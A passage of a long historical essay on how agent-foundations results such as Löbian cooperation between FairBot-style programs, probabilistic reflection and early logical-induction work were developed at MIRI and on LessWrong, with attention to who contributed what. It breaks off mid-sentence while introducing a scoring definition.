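# How agent-foundations results and framings were developed at MIRI and elsewhere

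## What agent foundations studies and what records its history left

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making for agents that are part of the world they act in. An agent here is anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person or a machine. Standard probability theory and decision theory treat an agent as if it were separate from its environment and already knew every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real agents are smaller than the world they have to model, have limited time to think, and must reason about themselves as well as their surroundings.

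Much of the work came from a few people at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI expected artificial intelligence to become more capable than people and wanted a theory of what it would take for such a machine to pursue its goals reliably. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician there, has estimated that over about a decade MIRI had an average of roughly four agent-foundations researchers whose progress outsiders could follow. In a field that small, a result often grew out of a few conversations, and one can ask in some detail what a person found alone and what came from others.

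### A far digit of π

If asked for the probability that some very distant digit of π is 0, when the digit is too far out to compute in the time available, most people would answer one in ten. Ordinary probability theory rules out this answer, even though it seems too easy to need a theory. Garrabrant's retrospective, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, dates a conversation about this question at MIRI to August 2014.

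*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If A implies B, the laws of probability require that P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose the digit is 0. Then "the digit is 0" follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is 0 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not 0, the same rule applied to "the digit is not 0" forces the probability that it is 0 to zero. A perfectly consistent reasoner therefore assigns "the digit is 0" a probability of 0 or 1 rather than one tenth. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

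The reasoner's uncertainty about the digit is called logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth logic already fixes. The reasoner can resolve it by thinking longer, whereas empirical uncertainty, such as doubt about a coin toss nobody has seen, requires looking.

An obvious repair is to enforce the rule only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 both proposed versions of this. But this doesn't settle what the reasoner should believe before it finds the proof. It could be nearly certain, without any grounds, that the digit is a 9 and still break no rule, though nobody would trust its methods. It is also unclear what would count as a solution. Researchers have mostly listed properties a good reasoner should have and then checked whether they can coexist, and some can't. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues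 defined an attractive way of assigning probabilities to sentences, and the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no algorithm can approximate it.

The digit matters to agents because an agent inside its environment faces the same difficulty everywhere. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda at the time, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that an agent that is part of the world cannot work out everything the rest of the world will do, even if it knows the rules exactly. The four topics they list under reliable agents include logical uncertainty and how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, given that the best-known formal models of learning treat the agent and the world as separate.

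Decision theory is on the list because it raises a problem similar to the puzzle about π. If an agent is a fixed program in a fixed world, logic determines its action, just as it determines the digit. To compare its options, the agent has to work out what would happen if the program did something that it does not do. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does) against an exact copy of itself. If the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, it will conclude that it should betray, even though the two moves cannot differ. A sound account of "what would happen if" has to include this link between the moves, and neither Soares and Fallenstein nor anyone else had a satisfactory account.

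### Löb's theorem

The remaining topic is self-trust, or how an agent can rely on a successor, or on its own later self, that reasons better than it does now. The main obstacle is Martin Löb's 1955 theorem. It shows that a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it already proves S.

A program that acts only on what it can prove might hand its work to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The goal is for the program to prove in advance that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. For each action, this means proving "if 'this action is safe' is provable, then this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, if the program could prove that statement for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones, so its proofs of safety would be worthless.

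The proof is short, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives it in full. Assume the system proves "if S is provable, then S". Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences gives a sentence B that is equivalent to "if B is provable, then S". If B were provable, the system could also prove that B is provable, and the two together would give S. So the system proves "if B is provable, then S is provable". Combined with the assumption, this gives "if B is provable, then S", which is equivalent to B. The system therefore proves B, so it also proves that B is provable, and S follows.

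Soares and Fallenstein call the difficulty this creates for self-trusting agents the Löbian obstacle. They raise the objection that the obstacle may be an artefact of formal logic, since practical agents will reason with probabilities. They reply that many of these obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics. That is a reason to keep studying the formal case, though it does not show that every workable kind of probabilistic reasoning inherits the problem.

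People in the field disagree about how relevant agent foundations is to existing AI. In the comments under *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment*, from 2026, one early contributor calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, with little connection to the systems now being developed. Another commenter doubts that intelligence is simple enough for theories like those of physics. The retrospective's author replies that physics, too, must have looked hopelessly messy before Newton. This disagreement affects what participants thought worth writing down, though the history of how people found the results does not depend on who is right.

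### Three periods and a late name

Garrabrant divides MIRI's work on agent foundations into three eras, each named after its central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, from 2001 to 2013; Benya Fallenstein, co-author of the agenda, from 2014 to 2016; and Garrabrant himself from 2017. He says that the people involved changed almost completely at each transition, and that the emphasis moved from self-reference around 2014 to the agent's place inside its environment, and later to abstraction.

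The division is convenient, but it is best read as a guide to who set the direction. Garrabrant proposed it while arguing that three different groups had converged on one subject, agency in general, and a clean break between the groups helps that case. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on the other side of the exchange, replied that a general theory of agency had not been the main aim for most of MIRI's history. The eras also overlap. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Fallenstein at a workshop in April 2013, well inside the Yudkowsky era, and Yudkowsky was still attending in December 2016. Logical induction, the result most closely associated with Garrabrant, dates from the Fallenstein years.

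The name "agent foundations" is newer than much of the work it covers. In 2010 or 2013, researchers filed such work under decision theory, logic or "Friendly AI". MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the agenda as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". A July 2016 update announced a new title that included "Agent Foundations", to help distinguish this programme from a second one on machine learning. MIRI then planned to give about half its time to each. By 2024 MIRI had moved further from research, and *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* described policy and communications as likely higher priorities than research.

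### What each kind of record can show

Retrospectives by participants give the most detail, and they are almost the only place where abandoned ideas appear. Garrabrant's account of logical induction includes a proposal that he and Demski worked on for months and then gave up, which nobody could reconstruct from the published theorem. But the account relies on memory. Garrabrant writes that he is not sure he had all the ideas behind his first forum post, in June 2013, when he wrote it, only that he had them at some point over the following year. He also wrote the account because people kept asking how a success had come about, which nobody asks about a year of thought that led nowhere.

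Dated forum posts are more reliable, but they show only that an idea existed by the date of the post. Garrabrant told Demski about his early proposal in December 2013 and wrote it up in June 2014, but he can no longer say which parts he had in December. Someone relying on the post alone would date the idea six months late and miss the conversation in between.

Formal papers can mislead about the order in which results were found as well as their dates. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, went online in April. Garrabrant already had the stronger result that superseded it, but that result became public only in September. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) mentioned "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" to come within weeks, so an outsider that summer could know that something existed but not what it was. Later revisions can also obscure when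 a paper was written. The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein carries a 2014 report number, but the circulating version has the 2016 title and cites papers from 2015. A dated draft would be better evidence of what researchers believed at the time, including their mistakes, but few drafts or working notes are public.

Garrabrant thinks the process of turning ideas into papers has always biased the subject matter towards AI, more strongly in the years when MIRI's funding was less stable. A paper's introduction may therefore explain why a result was published, which may not be why anyone looked for it.

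Author lists do not measure contribution. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) lists its six authors alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did what. The list does not include Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer whose unpublished work was the origin of one of the paper's central programs. According to MIRI's workshop page, the paper came from improvements that participants made to earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire during a three-week workshop in April 2013, with twelve people present. LaVictoire agrees about the workshop in a forum announcement with the same title as the paper, but he traces the paper's origin to ideas that had appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum. These accounts are compatible but start at different points, so a reader with only one of them would credit the wrong mix of people.

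Acknowledgements record some of the contributions that author lists leave out, but in little detail. Garrabrant and colleagues thank thirteen people by name, along with four groups, for "valuable comments and discussions". Demski is listed first because the names are in alphabetical order by first name. He had been Garrabrant's regular partner on the problem since the end of 2013, but a reader couldn't distinguish him from someone who had only corrected a draft by looking at the acknowledgements alone.

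The workshop page lists 27 meetings from November 2012 to July 2018, most with the names of attendees and some with a summary of results. It is good evidence of who attended but almost no evidence of who had the ideas, since the summaries credit "participants". Several entries from 2013 still describe results as "being written up", and the page does not show whether anyone finished. Unlike the other records, it includes meetings that led to no well-known result, so one can roughly estimate how often meetings succeeded. Nobody has a comparable count for solitary work, because people who think alone and fail seldom leave a dated record. Comparisons between the two therefore probably overstate how often solitary work succeeds.

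The page lists no workshops between the end of August 2015 and April 2016. Garrabrant found the central idea of logical induction in February 2016, so other people may have contributed to it, but he did not find it at a listed workshop.

### Solitary, closed and public work

Solitary work is easily confused with closed work in this history. Solitary work is thinking that one person does before telling anyone. Closed work is shared within a small group but not published. Public work is anything outsiders can read and criticise, including a rough forum post. Whether people work alone is a separate question from whether they publish, since a person can think alone and post the result the same evening, and ten people can work together for years without publishing.

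A single result can pass through all of these stages. Garrabrant had the main idea of logical induction alone and told his colleagues at once, but for much of the next six months they were unsure whether to make it public. Even if insight needs solitude, that by itself doesn't justify secrecy, and evidence that colleagues helped doesn't by itself show that publication would have helped too. The differences between working alone, sharing with colleagues and publishing matter most for the years after 2017, when MIRI kept much of its research closed, including its work on what it called deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense.

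### The questions to put to each case

We can compare results as different as a theorem and a way of framing a problem by asking who posed the problem, who took the decisive step and in what setting, who corrected it, and how long the work took. The first question deserves as much weight as the others because nobody in the field knew in advance what a solution would look like.

Löb's theorem is a useful test case because the exchange behind it took place largely in print. *The Henkin Sentence*, by Halbach and Visser, traces it step by step. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked, in the problem section of a journal, whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable or undecidable in the system. Georg Kreisel answered in 1953 that this depends on which formula is used to express "provable", and he gave one example that was provable and another that was refutable. Henkin had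 suggested simpler examples to him, which Kreisel reported in footnotes. In a review the next year, Henkin objected that formulas like Kreisel's did not really express provability. One of them amounted to "is provable or is equal to q", where q is a particular number, and this is a different proposition even if it holds of the same sentences. Löb then settled the question by proving that, under mild conditions on the formula for provability, every such sentence is provable.

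Henkin posed the problem, Kreisel gave the first answer, Henkin corrected it, and Löb took the decisive step, all within about three years. The printed exchange shows the order of events but little about the setting in which each man had his idea. The history is longer if one starts from Gödel's 1931 paper, which Halbach and Visser think already contained all the ingredients of Henkin's question, twenty-one years before he asked it.

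## Forum posts and first workshops, 2009 to 2013: cooperation proofs and probabilistic reflection

In the summer of 2010, Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's 1955 theorem to argue on LessWrong that two quite different programs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In November 2012, four people at a week-long MIRI workshop found a way for a reasoner to hold almost exact beliefs about its own probabilities, although a classical theorem rules out the corresponding beliefs about truth. When readers of the 2026 retrospective argued over what agent foundations had achieved, one sceptic singled out these two results to dispute.

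### Two decision theories kept back

Slepnev's post answered a question left over from a debate about agents that face copies of themselves. Under causal decision theory, a standard account in philosophy, an agent weighs only what its own action physically brings about, so it betrays its copy. By 2009 Yudkowsky had an alternative, timeless decision theory, which he often mentioned but had not published. That summer he listed some problems the theory could not yet handle. He said that explaining it would take a long series of posts, and that this was not his priority unless someone let him write it as a PhD thesis.

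Wei Dai, an independent researcher, decided not to wait. He opened *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, by remarking that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he had combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own. Dai considers a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y, so does every program logically equivalent to S, wherever in the world it runs. The agent should therefore compare outputs by their consequences for all of these programs together. It returns the Y that maximises

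Σ P_Y(E) U(E)

where E ranges over the possible histories of the programs the agent cares about, P_Y(E) is the probability of a history if S returns Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values that history.

The theory was later called "updateless" because the agent keeps considering possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai illustrated this with a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, had introduced in March. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100, so if the predictor is accurate, a program that pays ends with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. A program that refuses ends with $100 either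 way, so Dai's agent pays. The next year, Slepnev put the idea more plainly in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, writing that until you learn which of your copies you are, you should act as though you were all of them.

Dai left the calculation of P_Y to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine", which would have to handle logical uncertainty. He called that an open problem.

Yudkowsky congratulated Dai, who was surprised because he had spent days polishing the post, expecting to have to defend it fiercely. Dai asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that his own theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky replied that he had been saving the idea for a thesis or some other publication, because anyone who had that insight would find the rest fairly quickly. He had also been using the problem as a test for would-be AI researchers.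 On 19 August, six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

The summary's main example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how both machines are built, but has not done the multiplication, will conclude on hearing that the Mars calculator shows 56,088 that the Venus calculator shows the same number. But the usual rules for causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, treat the two displays as independent once one knows the starting state of each machine. Yudkowsky's remedy was to add a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. An agent's decision is also the result of a computation. In timeless decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were setting the node for that result, which also determines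 what every copy of the agent does, so it cooperates with its copy.

Dai's theory is easier to date than Yudkowsky's. *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began, includes an email of 29 March 2006, more than three years before the post, that Dai later called "a 2006 proto-UDT". It also lists a more distant precursor from January 1999. It gives no starting date for Yudkowsky's theory, but he wrote in August 2009 that the theory had been "hidden background" to a 2008 essay on causality and moral responsibility, so he had held it for at least a year. The two men reached their theories separately. Dai said his came from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that all mathematical structures exist.

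Criticism came quickly once the summary was public. A reader described in the comments a game in which you submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma among other programs that run timeless decision theory and know what you submitted. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Each of the other programs has an even chance of meeting its own kind or yours. Suppose yours follows causal decision theory and always betrays. The others calculate that they will average 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by betraying, so they cooperate and your program gets 6. It would have gotten 5 if you had submitted timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the theory for problems where others respond to what an agent decides, whereas in this game they respond to how it decides. He still found the dilemma interesting.

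Dai corrected his theory in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a complete policy, a list of what to do after every possible observation, instead of one action at a time. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* followed as a paper the same year. A reader complained that it ended before giving the promised formal presentation of the algorithm.

Some of the work also moved to a private mailing list. Gary Drescher, the author of a book on related problems, posed a puzzle there in April 2010 that Slepnev made public in May 2011. Dai proposed a further version of his theory on the list in 2011, and the idea behind it appeared in a public post in September 2013. People outside the list therefore learned of these ideas one or two years late.

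### Two programs that prove things about each other

Timeless decision theory could deal with copies, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that it was incomplete for computations that reason about each other without simulating each other exactly, as two AI systems built by different people would. He had suggested cooperating if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. The known way to turn this into code, which game theorists had described in the 1980s, was for each program to check that the other's source code was identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues call such a program CliqueBot, and point out that two CliqueBots written with different coding conventions would defect against each other. Having the programs simulate each other also fails, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish.

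Slepnev replaced simulation with proof. He posted *AI cooperation in practice* no later than 10 August 2010, the date of the earliest comment that links to it. It describes a program A that has its own source code and that of another program, B. A searches every proof up to some enormous length for one that shows A and B return the same answer. If it finds one, it returns 1, for "cooperate", and otherwise 0. B does the same, perhaps with a different proof system and a different length limit. Slepnev thought he could prove that both return 1, but he warned that he had studied the subject for only four days and that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete. If it was, he hoped someone else would find the correct answer.

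Dai asked whether the argument's intermediate proofs would fit under the length limit, and then how to build the self-referential sentence the argument depends on. Another reader went through the construction and thought the steps looked right. At Nesov's request, Slepnev moved the details to the forum's wiki, where he wrote as Cousin it.

Much of the confusion in the comments was about what A does against a program that always betrays. An outside observer can see that A will betray it too, because A cooperates only if it finds a proof that the two answers match, and no correct proof of this exists here. But A cannot use that argument, because it would have to assume that its own proof system is sound. It goes through all the proofs, finds no such proof and returns 0. Several readers confused what is true of a program with what the program can prove, and Slepnev corrected them one by one.

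He made only modest claims about the result's usefulness. He guessed that the programs would need a proof about 10,000 symbols long, which would mean trying something like 2^10,000 candidates. One reader estimated that a home computer could handle proofs of length 50, and a computer the size of the universe about 500.

The version that became standard is simpler. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection, with each program failing to find a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate.

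Suppose two people each write a FairBot. Let A now mean "the first cooperates with the second", B mean "the second cooperates with the first", and □ mean "Peano arithmetic proves that".

1. The first program cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B.
2. Putting these together, (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
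4. From steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Step 4 has the form "if S is provable, then S", where S is "A and B". Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Each program finds the proof that both cooperate if it searches far enough, and so both cooperate. Self-trust would require "if S is provable, then S" to hold for every sentence S. Here the programs' source code makes it hold for one S, the sentence that both programs cooperate.

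The result depends on the programs searching for proofs of cooperation. Two programs that betrayed if they found a proof that the other would betray, and cooperated otherwise, would betray each other by the same argument. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that betrays it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

### From the post to the paper

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* was announced on LessWrong on 7 June 2013, almost three years after Slepnev's post. Forum members kept writing about the subject in the meantime, in posts such as "Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents" (February 2012) and "Loebian cooperation, version 2" (May 2012), which both link to Slepnev's. The paper's acknowledgments include LessWrong readers who commented on a preprint.

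In a comment on the 2026 retrospective, someone who appears to be Slepnev says that the paper by Barasz and colleagues cites him for its main result. They do credit Slepnev twice with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, from an unpublished draft, and they reproduce the proof with his permission. Calling it the main result is debatable, since a good deal of the paper goes beyond that theorem.

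FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could betray it without penalty. The paper treats this as a real weakness and defends that view with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital but doesn't, and you still would not infect your friends to repay it.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent betrays DefectBot, which always betrays. The stronger system is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot betrays DefectBot. FairBot betrays DefectBot only because Peano arithmetic does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement,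 including that one, and it cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, betrays CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a program that betrays it.

Barasz and colleagues also showed that some check of this second kind is necessary. They studied "modal agents", programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour. If a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. They also found that no modal agent does best against every opponent, because for any two that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They ask whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "In a word, no, not yet". Real opponents seldom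 exchange source code reliably, and the proof searches might be impractically long.

Slepnev seems to have found the central argument on his own, and he published it at once. But he needed only four days with the logic, which suggests that the forum discussion had already framed the question so that it could be answered with a known theorem. The workshop participants generalized the argument and carefully described its limits.

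### The workshop of November 2012

MIRI's first workshop on logic, probability and reflection ran in Berkeley from 11 to 18 November 2012. MIRI's report lists four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. They wanted a way round the Löbian obstacle. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the 2013 post in which Yudkowsky presented the result, describes the obstacle. Under the most obvious design, an agent can trust only a successor whose proof system is weaker than its own, so each generation is mathematically weaker than the last.

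A theorem of Alfred Tarski's from 1936 stands in the way of the direct solution. No sufficiently expressive language can contain a predicate that picks out exactly its own true sentences, because one could use it to write "this sentence is not true". Christiano's idea was to give up on truth and ask for probability. The language would contain a symbol for the reasoner's own probabilities, and the reasoner's beliefs about them would be accurate in the following sense:

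if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

P(φ) is the probability that the reasoner assigns to the sentence φ. P('φ') is the reasoner's own expression for that number, which it can use inside other sentences. Whenever its probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does.

Yudkowsky tested the principle on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose the reasoner gives it 29%. By the principle, it is certain that its probability is below 30%, which makes the sentence true, so it should give the sentence 100%. If it gives 31%, it is certain that its probability is above 30%, so it should give the sentence 0%. That leaves exactly 30%. The reasoner is then certain that its probability lies between, say, 29.99% and 30.001%, but the principle does not require it to know whether the probability is below 30%. It can assign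 a 30% chance to the probability being slightly under 30% and a 70% chance to its being slightly over, which gives the sentence a probability of 30% without contradiction.

The strict inequalities make this possible, because a reasoner that knew its probabilities exactly would face the liar paradox again. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a single assignment of probabilities can satisfy the principle for every sentence of the language, but it provides no method for computing the assignment. One reply to Yudkowsky's post explains that no program could compute it in full, because no program can even give more than ½ to every sentence Peano arithmetic proves and less than ½ to every sentence it refutes.

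According to Yudkowsky's post, Christiano arrived at the workshop with the idea, including the plan to use a fixed-point theorem. The four of them then spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, or would not lead to a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they had a version that looked as if it might work. Yudkowsky thought they would have ended up with just more impossibility results if they had not been confident that a rational agent ought to be able to do this somehow.

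Yudkowsky told the story to persuade mathematicians that MIRI's problems were worth their time, so his account is not neutral, but it is fairly specific about credit. He credits Christiano with the starting idea, which predated the meeting, and describes the refutations as joint work. He does not say who proposed the version that survived.

The group kept the result to itself for about four months. When MIRI reported on the workshop in March 2013, it announced two applications: a definition of truth for use in reflective reasoning, and a probabilistic set theory in which any property defines a set, a rule that leads to Russell's paradox in ordinary logic. Yudkowsky was much more cautious about the set theory in his post on the draft, mentioning "whispers" of it and warning that it could easily not work out at all. Both sources agree that the work on the Löbian obstacle was unfinished. The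 group still needed a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

### Public readers and the draft

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* presented the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The mathematician John Baez wrote about it on Google+ and then at more length on his blog. Yudkowsky asked for feedback on LessWrong, where readers went through the proof line by line.

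One of them found that the main theorem, Theorem 2, was trivial as stated. The draft begins with a language L and adds the probability symbol P to get a larger language, L′. The theorem guaranteed accurate self-knowledge only for sentences of L. Those sentences cannot mention P, so they cannot refer to their own probabilities, and giving every sentence a probability of 0 or 1 would satisfy the theorem. The authors had meant L′ but left out the prime mark, and their proof did establish the stronger statement.

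A reply in the thread shows why the stronger statement is not trivial. L′ contains a sentence G that is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.5", and the reasoner can give G neither probability 0 nor probability 1. If it gives G a probability of 0, it is certain that P('G') is below 0.5, and so certain that G is true. If it gives G a probability of 1, it is certain that P('G') is above 0.5, and so certain that G is false. The reply's writer also remarked that everyone else seemed to have missed the mistake until then. The authors promised a corrected version soon.

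Other readers supplied a reference for the fixed-point theorem and a cleaner way to finish the proof, which the authors adopted. The authors also accepted the more technical point that the theorem did not allow the axioms of the starting theory to mention P, which could leave gaps when someone applied it. They had already revised the draft by 26 March.

Some comments were about how much the result achieved. Abram Demski disliked that the principle runs in only one direction, from the probability to the belief about it. He learned from a reply that a near-converse follows, since if the reasoner gives any positive probability to P('φ') lying between a and b, endpoints included, then its probability for φ does lie in that range. The two directions differ only at the endpoints. Christiano and his coauthors had tried to close that gap without success, and he compared it to the rounding errors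 that programmers put up with.

Another weakness matters more for self-trust. A reader tried and failed to derive a contradiction from the theory, but the replies showed that the reasoner gives probability 1 to each instance of the principle and probability 0 to the general statement that every instance holds. An agent deciding whether to rely on a successor cannot list in advance every sentence the successor will consider, so it would seem to need the general statement.

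A reader of the draft also tried to combine the theory with updateless decision theory. The example used a sentence G that is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.1". One action yields 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, and the other always yields 5. The reader found probabilities that satisfy every condition in the draft but lead the agent to take the 5. Because the agent is certain that it will take the 5, the reflection principle barely constrains its beliefs about what would happen if it took the other action. A second reader had met similar problems and concluded that the principle was too weak for this purpose.

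The second reader's reply also sketched a different use. If several players each choose the action with the highest expected value according to P, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Reflective oracles later expressed a similar idea more cleanly. They are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that call the device.

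### The workshops of 2013

MIRI planned its next workshop for 3 to 24 April 2013. Eight new people would join the original four for the first nine days, and the four would then continue alone. Besides the work on FairBot, MIRI lists an improved version of the reflection principle, which was "still being written up", and progress on Benya Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein's approach contributed to the study of what MIRI calls tiling agents, which can approve a successor they design, which can approve the next one, and so on, without the loss of strength that Yudkowsky described.

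The July workshop returned to the Löbian obstacle and to Demski's earlier work on probabilities for logical sentences. Its main result was negative and concerned statements that every number has some property a program can check. A reasoner might hope to become certain of the true ones by generalizing from individual cases. The participants proved that a reasoner that succeeds at this can end up assigning probability zero to true statements of a slightly more complicated kind.

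Dai, Slepnev, Drescher and Yudkowsky were all at the September workshop, four years after Dai's first post. According to MIRI, they made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory. Two days after the workshop ended, Slepnev published notes that contained the idea Dai had proposed on the private list in 2011. In December, nine months after writing about the draft, Baez, an established mathematician, came to a workshop to work on the problem. One case does not prove much, but posting the unfinished draft had brought MIRI his attention and corrections to a theorem.

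### Steinhardt's objection

In November 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued on LessWrong that theoretical research is inefficient and leaves important discoveries for small groups to make. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had been at the April workshop, disagreed. He wrote that MIRI kept bringing up Christiano's result as an example of important progress. He found the result interesting but felt that MIRI had oversold it.

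He doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter to a real AI. People predict their own behaviour tolerably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI should be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove things about programs, although no method can work for every program. He also criticized the work on FairBot and its relatives. He was not surprised that new theorems came easily, since MIRI had invented that kind of decision theory and nobody else studied it. He compared the work to his high school hobby of inventing mathematical objects and then studying their properties.

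Christiano conceded that his own result was "plausibly but not obviously" a significant contribution and that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance. He also agreed that the work on FairBot was a toy problem where one should expect fast progress. But he thought Steinhardt was missing the point about self-trust. People do reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs correspond to reality, but that did not mean anyone understood how they do it, and no known formal framework captured that reasoning.

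Another participant in the April workshop, apparently Fallenstein, asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of himself that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to its own code while keeping its values. Fallenstein argued that ordinary human judgement about each change would not be reliable enough, and knew of no way to reach the necessary confidence except formal proof. Steinhardt answered that the AI could choose to make only changes that are easy to verify, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and checking every transition between them. Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started from this same idea of demanding a proof of safety for each change. The Löbian obstacle arises when the new version will itself act on proofs.

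Christiano's concession more or less settles whether MIRI had oversold the result. The argument about the obstacle is harder to judge. Steinhardt's method would work for a successor simple enough to check exhaustively, but Fallenstein was worried about successors too complex for that. Neither could point to a self-modifying system that would test their disagreement.

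## The search for logical induction, June 2013 to January 2016

When Garrabrant introduced himself on LessWrong, he was a 23-year-old doctoral student in combinatorics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and had found the site about four months earlier. He spent the next two and a half years on logical uncertainty, first with people he met locally and later for MIRI. By January 2016 he and his colleagues had one method whose probabilities became consistent in the long run and another that gave sensible odds on questions like the value of a distant digit of π, but no method that did both.

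### An extra twenty dollars

In June 2013 Garrabrant posted *How should Eliezer and Nick’s extra $20 be split*. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had shared a taxi and found an extra $20 in the money they had pooled for the fare. Bostrom thought there was a 15% chance that it was his, and Yudkowsky thought there was a 20% chance that it was his. Garrabrant compared four ways of dividing the money, but he was more interested in a related question. If you give hypothesis A probability p and hypothesis B probability q, and then discover that A and B are equivalent, what should you now believe about both?

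In the comments he explained that only one of the four rules met all his conditions, which included leaving two equal probabilities unchanged and keeping a certainty certain. The rule shifts both probabilities by the same amount of evidence until they meet, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Yudkowsky's odds of owning the bill were 1 to 4 by his own estimate and 17 to 3 by Bostrom's. The rule gives him about 54% of the bill, or $10.87.

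Readers objected that the right answer depends on where p and q came from, because evidence shared by the two estimates should not be counted twice. Garrabrant apparently accepted this, but replied that he wanted a rule that used only p and q, for reasons he would not describe yet. His reply suggests that he already had at least part of the larger problem in mind.

### Two ways to choose a complete theory

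Axioms leave many sentences undecided. One approach to logical uncertainty assigns probabilities to all sentences at once, so that they describe a random way of completing the theory. An assignment is coherent if it gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ.

Garrabrant proposed starting with any probabilities and repeatedly repairing them with a version of the taxi rule. Suppose φ has probability 50%, "φ and ψ" 40%, and "φ and not ψ" 30%. The two parts add up to 70%, but they should add up to the probability of φ. If the three sentences carry equal weight, the repair multiplies the odds of φ by some factor and divides the odds of each part by the same factor, which is chosen to make the new probabilities add up correctly. The results are about 57%, 33% and 24%.

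He conjectured that the repairs would settle on one particular assignment, which he described in *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, written in June 2014 and reposted about a year later. Give each sentence φ a fixed positive weight μ(φ), with shorter sentences weighing more. Let M be a model, which here means a complete and consistent way of settling every sentence. The score of P in M is

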